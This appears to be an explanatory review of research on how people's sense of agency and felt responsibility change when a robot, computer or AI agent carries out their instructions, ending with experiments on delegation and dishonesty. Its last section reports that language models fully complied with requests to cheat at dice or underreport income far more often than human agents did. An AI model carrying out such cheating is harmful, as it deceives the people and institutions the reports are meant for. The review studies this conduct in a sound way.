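An AI agent is a machine, but it can seem to decide things for itself, since it may choose a file, word a message and give reasons for both. If commanders feel more responsible whenever the executor is not a person, the manager should feel more responsible for an email her agent sent than for one a human assistant sent. But if felt responsibility depends on whether the executor seems to have a will of its own, the agent might reduce hers as much as the assistant would. The 2022 experiment does not show which is right, because its robot only pressed the button that the commander had chosen.

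People can react to a robot much as they do to a human. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, had 30 people play a game in which they had to stop an inflating balloon on a screen before it burst. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it burst. They sometimes played alone and sometimes with a small robot called Cozmo, which could also stop the balloon. After each trial, they rated, from 1 to 8, how much control they had over the number of points they lost. When they had stopped the balloon themselves, their ratings averaged 6.50 when playing alone and 6.23 when playing with the robot.

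In another experiment, the researchers replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down, which also stopped the balloon. The pump did not significantly lower people's ratings. When another group played with both the robot and a human, the two lowered ratings by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the robot lowered ratings because people saw it as acting intentionally. On this account, an AI agent that seems to make its own decisions should affect people more as the human did than as the button-pressing device did.

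However, the drop was only about a quarter of a point, and participants rated their control rather than their responsibility. They also shared a task with the robot instead of giving it orders. Ciardo and colleagues think having a body may also matter, since earlier studies found that people did not treat a desktop computer as a fellow agent. Most AI agents have no body, but they can hold a conversation, which the robot didn't do in this game.

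Attributing intentions to a machine does not necessarily weaken every part of a person's sense of agency. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found that people showed binding for a humanoid robot's actions, and that binding was stronger in those more inclined to attribute intentions to robots. Galang, Cracco and colleagues (2025), in *Sense of Agency During Group Control*, had people make virtual human-like figures clap or streetlamps turn on. Participants reported more agency when a larger share of the group responded, and this effect was stronger for the human-like figures than for the streetlamps. People may therefore feel more like the cause of an action they ordered when a human-like agent carries it out, even if they can also share the responsibility with that agent.

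The most direct comparison between AI and human partners asked people to imagine a teammate rather than someone carrying out their orders. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member team whose processing of bank loans had caused harm, for example by discriminating against applicants. The scenarios left unclear which member was at fault. When people imagined themselves in the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale if their teammate was an AI system than if it was a human. This is closer to the result with the button-pressing robot than to the one with Cozmo.

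Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, bound by its instructions and role. They tested this explanation in an experiment and it fitted the data, but participants judged another person's responsibility, not their own. If the explanation also holds for people who give orders to AI agents, the extra responsibility they feel should shrink as agents come to seem more autonomous.

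## What do people feel when they instruct a computer or supervise an automated system?

When people gave orders to another person, they seemed to feel that they had caused that person's keypress but not the tone it produced. Didion and colleagues tested whether the same happens when people give orders to a computer. Their two online experiments used a simple program that responded to single keypresses, so the results apply to today's AI agents only by analogy.

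### Telling a computer which way to move something

In the first experiment, which had usable data from 35 people, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. The voice replaced the human follower's keypress. In the general condition, participants pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. In the specific condition, they pressed one of four arrow keys and the voice named the direction they had chosen.

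The gaps between these events lasted 200 to 700 milliseconds, and participants knew before each trial which gap they would estimate. After the researchers adjusted for the true lengths, people's estimates were shortest for the gap between keypress and beep, longer for the one between beep and voice, and longest for the one between voice and movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to any of these estimates.

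Didion and colleagues had misgivings about this design because a beep seldom comes between an instruction and the response in ordinary computer use, and because participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment dropped the beep and replaced the square with a ghost-shaped game character that moved left or right to win or lose 10 points. Participants pressed an arrow key or the space bar, the voice named a direction 300 to 700 milliseconds later, and the character moved 200 to 600 milliseconds after that. The analysis included 47 people. When they could choose the direction, they chose the winning one on 99% of trials, so they were evidently paying attention.

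The adjusted error for the gap between keypress and voice averaged −41.9 milliseconds, significantly below zero. For the gap between voice and movement, it averaged +30.6 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the movement that followed. Once again, choosing the direction did not affect the estimates.

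Participants' ratings of how far they had caused the movement were mostly low when the computer picked the direction and mostly high when they had chosen it themselves. The ratings were low even when the computer's random choice had won them points, so people were not just taking credit for good results. Giving a specific instruction led people to judge that they had caused the outcome, even though the computer carried out the instruction.

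### Do the time estimates show a missing feeling of agency?

The data don't fully support the conclusion about the movement. The longer a gap was, the more people tended to underestimate it. To remove this tendency, Didion and colleagues fitted a line that predicted the error from the gap's true length, then analysed the residuals (the actual errors minus the predicted ones). When a line is fitted in the standard way, the residuals average zero across all the trials. If they average below zero for one of two gaps, they must average above zero for the other, whatever the participants felt.

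For example, suppose people underestimated the gap between keypress and voice by 100 milliseconds and the gap between voice and movement by 28. The average error is −64, and subtracting it leaves errors of −36 and +36. If people instead overestimated the same gaps by 20 and 92 milliseconds, the average error would be +56, and subtracting it would again leave −36 and +36. The adjusted figures are identical even though both gaps seemed too short in the first case and too long in the second.

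The published figures of −41.9 and +30.6 don't cancel out exactly, presumably because the researchers removed some extreme trials after fitting the line. Subtracting an average could also explain the results for the three gaps in the first experiment, where the adjusted errors were below zero, about zero and above zero. Any three evenly rising numbers show this pattern once their average is subtracted from each.

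The tests against zero therefore show only that the two gaps differed by about 72 milliseconds, a highly significant difference. They can't show that binding was present for the computer's response and absent for the movement. Didion and colleagues say the unadjusted errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern, but they don't report them. Even these errors would mix binding with people's habits in using numbers.

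The difference between the gaps is also hard to interpret, because binding links a person's own action to its effect, and the gap between voice and movement began with the computer's action. Someone could feel that their keypress had moved the character without perceiving the voice and the movement as closer together. People also had to time different events, from a keypress to a spoken word in one gap and from a spoken word to a visible movement in the other, and they may time a word from its start or its end.

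A better test would ask people to estimate the time from their own keypress to the movement, both when the computer carried out their instruction and when the key moved the character directly. Without this comparison, it is unknown whether people feel less agency over an outcome because a computer produced it. Didion and colleagues also take their results to support the idea that people treat computers much as they treat other people, but neither experiment included a human follower.

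The ratings do not depend on the time estimates, so these problems leave the effect of a specific instruction intact.

### Supervising an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, varied how much of the task people did, whereas Didion and colleagues varied only whether people chose the direction. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft on a set route. When another aircraft got in the way, the system marked it with a red circle. The person or the computer then chose, entered and engaged a new heading for the supervised aircraft.

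A green light and a sound signalled when the new heading took effect. A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

| Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it | Estimates of the delay | Ratings of causation |
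|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | Shortest | Highest |
| Computer | Person | Person | Longer | Lower |
| Computer | Computer | Person | Longer still | Lower still |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | Longest | Lowest |

Each increase in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings, and every change was statistically significant. At the three lower levels of automation, participants pressed the same button and estimated the delay from that press, so the differences between those levels must come from what they had done beforehand, such as deciding on the heading. Under full automation, they pressed nothing and estimated the delay from the green light, so the different starting point may explain part of the change between the third level and full automation.

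These estimates seem to conflict with those of Didion and colleagues, in which choosing a direction made no difference. The length of the delays may explain this. Automation had no significant effect on Berberian's participants at a delay of 750 milliseconds, only at longer ones, and all of Didion's delays were under 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. Choosing and entering a heading is also more work than picking an arrow key, and people who have just been busy may pay less attention to passing time, which could shorten their estimates without changing how much agency they felt.

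Berberian and colleagues also calculated each person's correlation between estimates and ratings across the four levels. The correlations averaged −0.84, which they take as evidence that binding is a good measure of agency. But each correlation uses only four pairs of numbers, and both measures changed steadily with automation, so they would correlate strongly even if they had nothing else in common.

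When participants only engaged a manoeuvre that the computer had planned, they rated themselves as having caused it less than when they had planned it themselves. Engaging the computer's plan is similar to approving an action that an AI agent has prepared. However, participants rated causation, not responsibility, and no real aircraft was at risk.

### How much help is too much?

An automated system can also take over part of the movement itself. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) had 24 people use a mouse to hit one of two targets on a screen. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each hit, and the participants estimated the delay. The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target. With mild or medium help, the pointer moved only while the person was moving the mouse. With high help,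 it went to the target by itself once the person had left the starting area.

| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

The errors hardly changed between no help and mild help, then rose by 26 milliseconds between mild and medium help, the only significant difference between neighbouring levels. Coyle and colleagues had expected the sense of agency to decline gradually. They suggest instead that there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help without reducing people's sense of control, an idea that is attractive to designers.

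The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall difference between the four levels was only just significant (p = 0.05), and four levels are too few to locate a threshold. Many people in the pilot studies had not noticed that medium help differed from mild help, so medium help was not obviously intrusive. Participants didn't rate their agency or responsibility, so we don't know whether they would have reported any loss of control.

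Another experiment in the same paper shows that binding can change while a person's control stays the same. Eighteen people produced a beep by either pressing a button or tapping their own forearm, and the beep always followed 250 milliseconds later. Total binding averaged 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the arm, which evidently feels different to tap but gives no more control over the beep. Binding may be an even poorer guide when people work with a machine. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, it reflected people's sense of agency when they shared a task with another person but not with a computer.

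### Felt responsibility when people use generative AI

A few recent experiments measured felt responsibility directly. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task alone or with an assistant based on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Using the assistant lowered people's felt responsibility, apparently because the text felt less like their own. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026) expected a similar effect in knowledge workers who wrote with and without generative AI, and their pre-study found significant initial differences.

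These results are the closest experimental evidence that AI assistance weakens felt responsibility, but a writing assistant produces text and leaves the person to decide what to do with it, whereas an AI agent may also send it. AI assistance also does not always make people feel less involved. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) found that designers who used a large language model to rethink a design problem did not report less agency than those who worked without one.

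Evidence from people who use actual AI agents comes mostly from surveys. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 software students who had built applications in pairs with coding agents, which write and edit programs on request. 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, but 52% felt responsible for its defects. On average they didn't know the code well, and 6 of the 17 who felt responsible could not have modified it without the agent.

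So people can feel responsible for work they neither did nor fully understand. The survey doesn't show whether the agents weakened that feeling, because no students wrote a similar application by hand. Students were also expected to answer for what their agents produced, which may have encouraged them to say they felt responsible.

Professional programmers take a similar view. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), early adopters in 2025 held themselves fully accountable even though the agent might do most of the work, and developers in 2026 mostly agreed. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reports interviews with people who turn to AI for emotional support. Many of them said that users are mainly responsible for bad outcomes because they control the conversation. These are opinions about who should answer for what an AI system does, and someone can hold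 them sincerely and still feel little when something goes wrong.

People can also feel in charge while supervising poorly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes introduced an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

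### What an instruction leaves open

An arrow key leaves the computer nothing to decide. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users often give AI agents vague instructions, and so hand over much of the authority over how to do the task. If Didion's participants judged that they had caused the movement because they chose its direction, users should feel less like the cause of anything their instructions leave the agent to decide.

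Some evidence supports this. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) studied users of AI companions that can act without a prompt. One user had set the time at which her companion would wake up, but regarded what it did next as its own choice. Observers make a similar distinction when they judge someone else's case. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), observers rated how far the human and the AI system had each caused the outcome. When the human had set both the goal and the means, the ratings averaged 89 for the human and 52 for the AI system. When the AI system had chosen the means, they averaged 25 and 69. But observers were assigning blame to others, and people may judge themselves more leniently or more harshly.

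The closest experimental parallel with generative AI concerns ownership. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, report that people feel more ownership of a story written by an AI assistant when they have given it a longer prompt. This could be because longer prompts usually specify more or because they take more effort to write. People can also feel that a story is theirs without feeling responsible for the harm it does.

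Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes separating agency over a decision from agency over a bodily action and over an outcome. In these terms, a person who gives a specific instruction makes more of the decision. The bodily action stays almost the same, since Didion's participants pressed one key in either condition, and their time estimates also stayed almost the same. A specific instruction also doesn't give the person control over everything that follows. The manager could specify exactly which file to send and still not foresee that the client would pass it on.

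### From game points to real money

Suppose the manager asks her agent to buy an office chair. If she names the model, the shop and the price, she is much like someone who presses the left arrow. If she asks for "something comfortable", the agent chooses all three. She still decides more than someone who presses the space bar, because she wanted a chair and will get one. The game experiment suggests she would feel more like the cause of the purchase if she had specified the chair.

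It is much weaker evidence of how she would feel if the money were lost. The computer in the game repeated each instruction aloud and never got one wrong, and the character moved within 1.3 seconds of the keypress. A bad move lost the player 10 points and harmed nobody else. An agent with a payment card can misunderstand a request, buy from a dishonest seller or spend money that belongs to the user's employer. Didion and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to personal agents or to instructions with greater consequences.

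When someone buys something through an AI agent, the company that provides the agent is also involved, and the game had no such role. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot lowered people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Control over the robot's programming raised their sense of agency. If people react to AI agents the same way, a precise instruction may not make the manager feel fully in charge of a system that another company built and can change.

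The study closest to her situation did not measure felt responsibility. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use OpenClaw, a real agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least when it had to email a professor. Some regretted delegating when it acted without showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the result as successful. Researchers could use the same set-up to study felt responsibility by varying how much the instructions specify, letting some of the actions go wrong, and asking people how responsible they feel for the damage.

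## What does it mean when time estimates and responsibility ratings disagree?

Commanders in the 2018 experiments said they felt very responsible, although their time estimates were no different from a bystander's. The disagreement was sharper in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026). When people believed an artificial partner might act in their task, they reported less control than when they worked alone, but their time estimates showed stronger binding. If both measures reflected a single sense of agency, it would have had to weaken and strengthen at the same time.

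### A partner called Bobby

In the first of two online experiments, participants pressed the space bar to stop a circle growing on the screen. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if they waited too long, it turned red and they lost the most. They did this alone in one block of 24 trials, and in another with "Bobby", a partner shown as a smiling face. Bobby was a simple program, not an AI agent. The researchers set it to respond on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its full size. In a third block, participants watched the circle stop by itself.

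A tone sounded when the participant pressed the key, and the circle changed colour 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later. A message then confirmed who had stopped the circle. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap between the tone and the colour change had lasted, and rated from 1 to 100 how much control they had felt over the outcome. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant had acted.

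The second experiment used longer gaps and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The table gives the estimated gap as a share of the true one, so a lower number means stronger binding. The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second.

| Condition | Estimated gap, first experiment | Control, first experiment | Estimated gap, second experiment | Control, second experiment |
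|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 68.7 | 0.89 | 71.6 |
| Bobby only watches | not included | not included | 0.87 | 69.7 |
| Bobby may act | 0.91 | 63.5 | 0.84 | 62.0 |

The fall in reported control is well supported. Across both experiments, the data were more than 1,000 times as likely if Bobby's ability to act affected it as if it didn't. For binding, the ratio was only 3, usually the minimum researchers accept as support. The difference in binding in the first experiment was about 56 milliseconds on a gap of 800.

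Le and colleagues conclude that binding grew stronger because Bobby could act, not because it was present. The second experiment doesn't establish this, because binding when Bobby only watched did not differ significantly from binding in either of the other two conditions. People's time estimates were also crude, rising by only 80 milliseconds in the first experiment when the true gap rose by 400.

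The choice of trials may matter too. Bobby stopped the circle only late in its growth, so it took over some trials in which the participant was still waiting. The remaining trials may therefore have included more early presses than the trials people did alone. Le and colleagues found that how often people acted did not predict either measure, but how early they acted could still have had an effect.

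### Why a possible partner lowers ratings

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people take less responsibility because others could act too. The usual example is an emergency in a crowd, where each person holds back from calling for help because someone else may already have called. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked whether this is only an excuse made afterwards. Their participants stopped a rolling ball before it crashed, either alone or with a co-player who could also stop it. Participants reported less control when the co-player could have acted, even though it was always obvious who had stopped the ball. They also showed a smaller feedback-related negativity, a brain voltage that follows news of a result, so they may have paid less attention to the outcome.

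The researchers' explanation is that, before pressing the key, a person with a possible partner has to think about what the partner will do. This makes it harder to decide whether and when to act. Because the decision felt less clear, the person then feels less in control of what follows.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, looked for these steps in the brains of 20 people as they stopped an inflating balloon. Participants rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when a co-player could have acted. The precuneus, an area often active when people think about other people's minds, was more active on those trials. It was also more active when people reported less control, although that link was not significant after correction for the number of areas tested. But precuneus activity did not statistically account for the co-player's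 effect on the ratings, so the middle step of the explanation remains unproven.

Having a co-player lowered people's ratings by about the same amount whether they had lost many points or few. If people had been using the co-player as an excuse, the drop should have been larger after large losses.

This explanation also fits Ciardo and colleagues' finding that a robot lowered ratings and an air pump did not, since a pump has no plans for people to think about. Bobby had no body, so an agent doesn't seem to need a physical presence to lower ratings. However, people's scores on a questionnaire about how readily they see human qualities in machines and other non-human things did not predict their ratings when they worked with Bobby.

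Even a partner who does nothing may make people feel less responsible for a result. In *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action* (Hughes and Gooding, 2025), 46 people moved a pointer like the one on a Ouija board, supposedly together with another player. On some trials the other player never touched it, but participants still rated their responsibility for the result lower than when they knew they were moving the pointer alone.

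Another, simpler explanation is that the ratings are accurate. When people worked alone, the circle turned red unless they pressed the key. With Bobby there, it might have stopped anyway, so the outcome depended less on them. They could report this correctly even if their decision had felt perfectly clear. A manager who answers a client's email herself, knowing her AI agent would otherwise have answered it, is in the same position. These experiments show much less about how she would feel if the agent had answered, because the ratings came only from trials in which the person acted.

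### Is a computer partner different from a human one?

Le and colleagues made no prediction about binding, but they offer two explanations for its increase. One is that people working with Bobby had more choice, since they could leave the circle to their partner, and earlier experiments had found stronger binding when people had more options. The other is that the brain may track its own actions more closely when it has to tell them apart from a partner's.

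An older experiment suggests the opposite. In 2011, Obhi and Hall had people tap a touchpad to produce a tone while a partner, either a person or a computer, sat hidden behind a curtain. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* explains that participants thought the partner could also cause the tone, but they always caused it themselves, and the researchers gave them false feedback about who had done so. With a human partner, participants showed binding whoever they thought had caused the tone. With a computer, they showed none, even when they knew they had caused it. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* takes this to mean that people form a joint "we-agency" with other humans, and that a computer partner suppresses even the feeling of agency over one's own actions.

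If that were generally true, binding should have disappeared when people worked beside Bobby. The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Obhi and Hall's participants had to be told who had caused each tone, while Bobby's partners could see whether their own keypress had stopped the circle. Bobby also had a name and a face. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

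A third result fits neither pattern. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, 46 students used motorised arms to push a cursor onto a virtual button, which produced a tone. They controlled the cursor alone, jointly with another student, or jointly with a computer that picked a button and pulled their hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated their sense of agency at an average of 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer, but their average time estimates hardly differed, at about 495, 518 and 488 milliseconds.

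In the human pairs, the 22 people who felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than the 19 who did not, and those who led the movement showed stronger binding than those who followed. The researchers found no link between binding and reported agency with the computer partner, but all except two participants reported low agency there, so the ratings barely varied. The experiment therefore can't show that binding reflects agency only when the partner is human.

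### Does binding measure agency at all?

Binding can persist even when a machine pulls a person's hand to the button, which is hard to explain if binding is a sign of agency. One explanation is that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another. Causes and effects usually occur close together, so someone who is unsure how long a gap lasted, but believes the first event caused the second, tends to underestimate it. On this view, a keypress produces binding because people know it causes the tone, and their intention adds nothing. Kong traces the argument to work by Buehner and Humphreys (2009), among others, and lists predictability and attention as further possible sources of binding.

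The causal view can explain much of the contrast between a voluntary keypress and a twitch triggered by a magnetic pulse. Participants had no reason to think the twitch had caused the tone, so the two should not have seemed closer together in time than they were. The view explains less easily why they seemed further apart.

Several experiments have tried to produce binding without intention. Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found binding in people who kept still while watching a virtual copy of their arm press a button. Kirsch and colleagues (2019) found that binding grew with the probability that two events were causally linked, not with how intentional the action was. In the virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), 34 people perceived shorter gaps after passive movements than after active ones when the true gap was 400 or 600 milliseconds. *The sense of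 agency in near and far space* (2026) calls it a misinterpretation to treat binding as a measure of implicit agency.

Defenders of binding accept that causation contributes to it, but they argue, as do Le and colleagues, that a well-matched comparison can still isolate what intention adds. If a keypress causes a tone after the same delay in two conditions, and the only difference is whether the person chose to press, causation alone can't explain a difference in binding. They also point out that Wiesing and Zimmermann's (2024) results contradict those of Suzuki and colleagues. The pooled analysis of 75 studies also supports their view, since binding depended on how voluntary the action was. But pooling can't remove a flaw that the original experiments share, such as a passive condition in which the movement is also harder to predict.

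Intention seems to affect the perceived time of an action. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), a device read a participant's brain activity and moved the participant's hand by stimulating the muscles. When the researchers triggered a movement the participant had not intended, the participant perceived it 171 milliseconds later than an intended one. The perceived time of the tone that followed did not change. Research on delegation is mostly about outcomes, so this result gives only limited support for using binding there.

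The dispute weakens some earlier findings more than others. When Caspar and colleagues compared free choices with orders, the participant's keypress caused the tone in both cases, so perceived causation alone does not readily explain why binding was weaker under orders. It could more easily explain the findings of Didion and colleagues, who compared two time gaps, only one of which began with the person's own keypress.

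### Do the two measures go together?

*Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested whether people with stronger binding also report more agency. In one task, 78 people pressed a key that produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds, then held down a key to reproduce the gap. As a baseline, they also reproduced gaps between two tones that a computer played. After each block of keypresses, they used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that they had produced the tones.

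Binding was clear on average, and people who showed more of it at one delay tended to show more at the others (correlations of 0.41 to 0.72). But its correlations with the ratings were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, none significant. Dewey and Knoblich conclude that binding, at least when measured this way, is not a good substitute for asking people.

The ratings behind their result may have reflected how people use a nine-point scale more than how much agency they felt, because participants could hardly doubt that they had caused the tones. A correlation across people also doesn't show whether the two measures change together between conditions. Two people who use the scale differently may both give lower ratings and show weaker binding when someone orders them to act. The 2021 study of obedience avoided some of these problems by correlating the changes in the two measures under orders, and those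 changes did tend to go together.

Other experiments have made the measures disagree by changing the situation. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) gave people a virtual hand that followed their movements half the time, after a period in which it had always or never done so. When a short break separated the two periods, both measures showed lower agency after the hand had always followed than after it had never followed. Without the break, this effect reversed in the ratings but not in binding. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two measures draw on different information.

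The measures sometimes move together. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026), people who felt detached from themselves after gazing into a mirror showed a weaker sense of agency on both. Researchers cannot infer binding from ratings or ratings from binding, but the evidence does not show that the two are unrelated.

### What ratings get wrong

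Ratings can be wrong, just as time estimates can. In the first experiment with Bobby, people who watched the circle stop by itself rated their control over the outcome at 32 out of 100 on average, although they had none. Some may have been rating how well they could predict the result, or avoiding the end of the scale.

People also claim more responsibility when things go well. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 people rated their responsibility higher after good outcomes than after bad ones whenever they had a say in the decision, whether alone or with a partner. The bias was no larger when they shared the decision, so it can't easily explain why having a partner lowers ratings. But it makes it risky to compare ratings from a group whose AI agent succeeded with ratings from a group whose agent failed.

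Studies also differ in how they ask about responsibility. Hughes and Gooding asked how far "you, rather than your partner" were responsible, which makes responsibility a fixed amount that two players divide. Caspar and colleagues let commanders and executors each claim up to 100%. A study could find that a partner reduces responsibility if it used the first question, when it would find no change using the second.

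People can also read "responsible" as meaning that they caused the outcome, that they deserve blame for it, or that they will have to put it right. Delegating to an AI agent may weaken their sense of having caused the outcome and strengthen their sense of having to put it right, since the agent can't apologise to anyone. If half the participants in a study rated the first and half rated the second, the average might not change. Asking separately about cause, control, blame and duty would avoid this problem.

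### Which claims rest on which measure?

A claim about felt responsibility needs ratings to support it. A study that measured only binding would have missed the large changes in commanders' felt responsibility in the 2018 keyboard experiment. Binding can support a claim about the immediate feeling of agency, but only if the outcome has the same cause, delay and predictability in each condition. The evidence is stronger when both measures agree, because they have different weaknesses.

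| Claim | Ratings | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on orders weakens agency and felt responsibility | Much lower responsibility | Weaker in most experiments, unchanged in one |
| Automating more of a task weakens agency | Lower causation | Weaker, but only at delays of 1.5 seconds or more |
| People who give orders feel responsible | High responsibility | No stronger than a bystander's |
| A specific instruction makes people feel more like the cause | Higher causation | No change |
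| A partner who might act weakens agency | Lower control | Slightly stronger |
| Writing with an AI assistant lowers felt responsibility | Lower responsibility | Not measured |
| Too much computer help with a mouse weakens agency | Not measured | Slightly weaker |

Only the first two claims have support from both measures, and neither claim comes from research on AI agents. The evidence that people feel responsible for what they ask others to do comes from ratings. Ratings are the right kind of evidence for the manager's case, as long as the question specifies what she is rating her responsibility for.

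## Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Psychologists mostly ask people how responsible they feel, while economists who study delegation observe what people do with money. These economists have a simple theory of why anyone would pay someone else to act. A selfish or dishonest act brings a gain, but it also brings the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as a person who does such things. If acting through someone else reduces that discomfort, some people will delegate acts they would not do themselves.

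Suppose a woman could keep $4 that should go to someone else. Taking it herself would trouble her as much as losing $5, but having an agent take it would trouble her only as much as losing $2. She would not take the money herself, because she would feel $1 worse off. Through an agent she would feel $2 better off, so she would pay up to $2 to use one. Someone with no scruples would take the $4 directly and have no reason to pay an agent. The theory therefore predicts that delegation mainly changes the behaviour of people who have scruples. It does not explain why taking the money through an agent troubles them less, and lower felt responsibility is only one possible reason.

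Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested the idea with human agents. In three experiments, people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The people who hired agents never had to refuse anyone money themselves, because they could hire an agent who would do it for them.

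### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people that tested whether machines have the same effect. In the basic task, a participant saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. A participant who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents.

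In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. The researchers tested three ways of instructing the program.

| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported each roll | About 95% |
| The person wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| The person picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
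| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The people who chose to delegate behaved almost exactly like those who had been required to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a one as a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never mentions lying and lets the program work out how to make the money. This fits the finding that people feel less like the cause of an outcome when they did not specify it in their instruction.

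The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, however. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person picking at random would choose it 14% of the time, which is about the share that the researchers observed. Picking at random among the three training sets would make 33% of people honest, and writing random rules would make almost nobody honest, so the percentages are not directly comparable. People were not necessarily choosing at random, and the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead. But someone who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise between two reasonable-sounding goals and not thought of it as a lie.

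Deniability also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Honesty may have fallen because delegation reduces the number of separate lies. Eight of the ten rolls were below six, so a participant who reported the rolls personally had to enter eight false numbers to get the full 60 cents. A participant who wrote rules gave all the instructions in advance and never entered a false report. The experiment can't show whether this caused the drop.

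In the second experiment, the researchers predicted that more people would delegate if they could use the dial or the training sets, because these offered more moral cover. But about half delegated whichever method they had. People therefore probably delegated for some reason other than cheating, such as avoiding a tedious task, and then cheated more if the instructions made it easy.

### Instructions in ordinary language

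People usually tell AI agents what to do in words. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a large language model, GPT-4, to report die rolls on their behalf. They then said what they had wanted each agent to report. By these accounts, about 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Some instructions were vague. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one person told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

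There was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human to. A further experiment used a task closer to everyday life. The 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent raters who read the instructions did not notice it.

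The agents' responses differed much more. When people asked for the maximum amount of cheating at dice, human agents fully complied about 40% of the time and language models about 95%. In the tax task, the figures were about 25% and 60%. The human agents often refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

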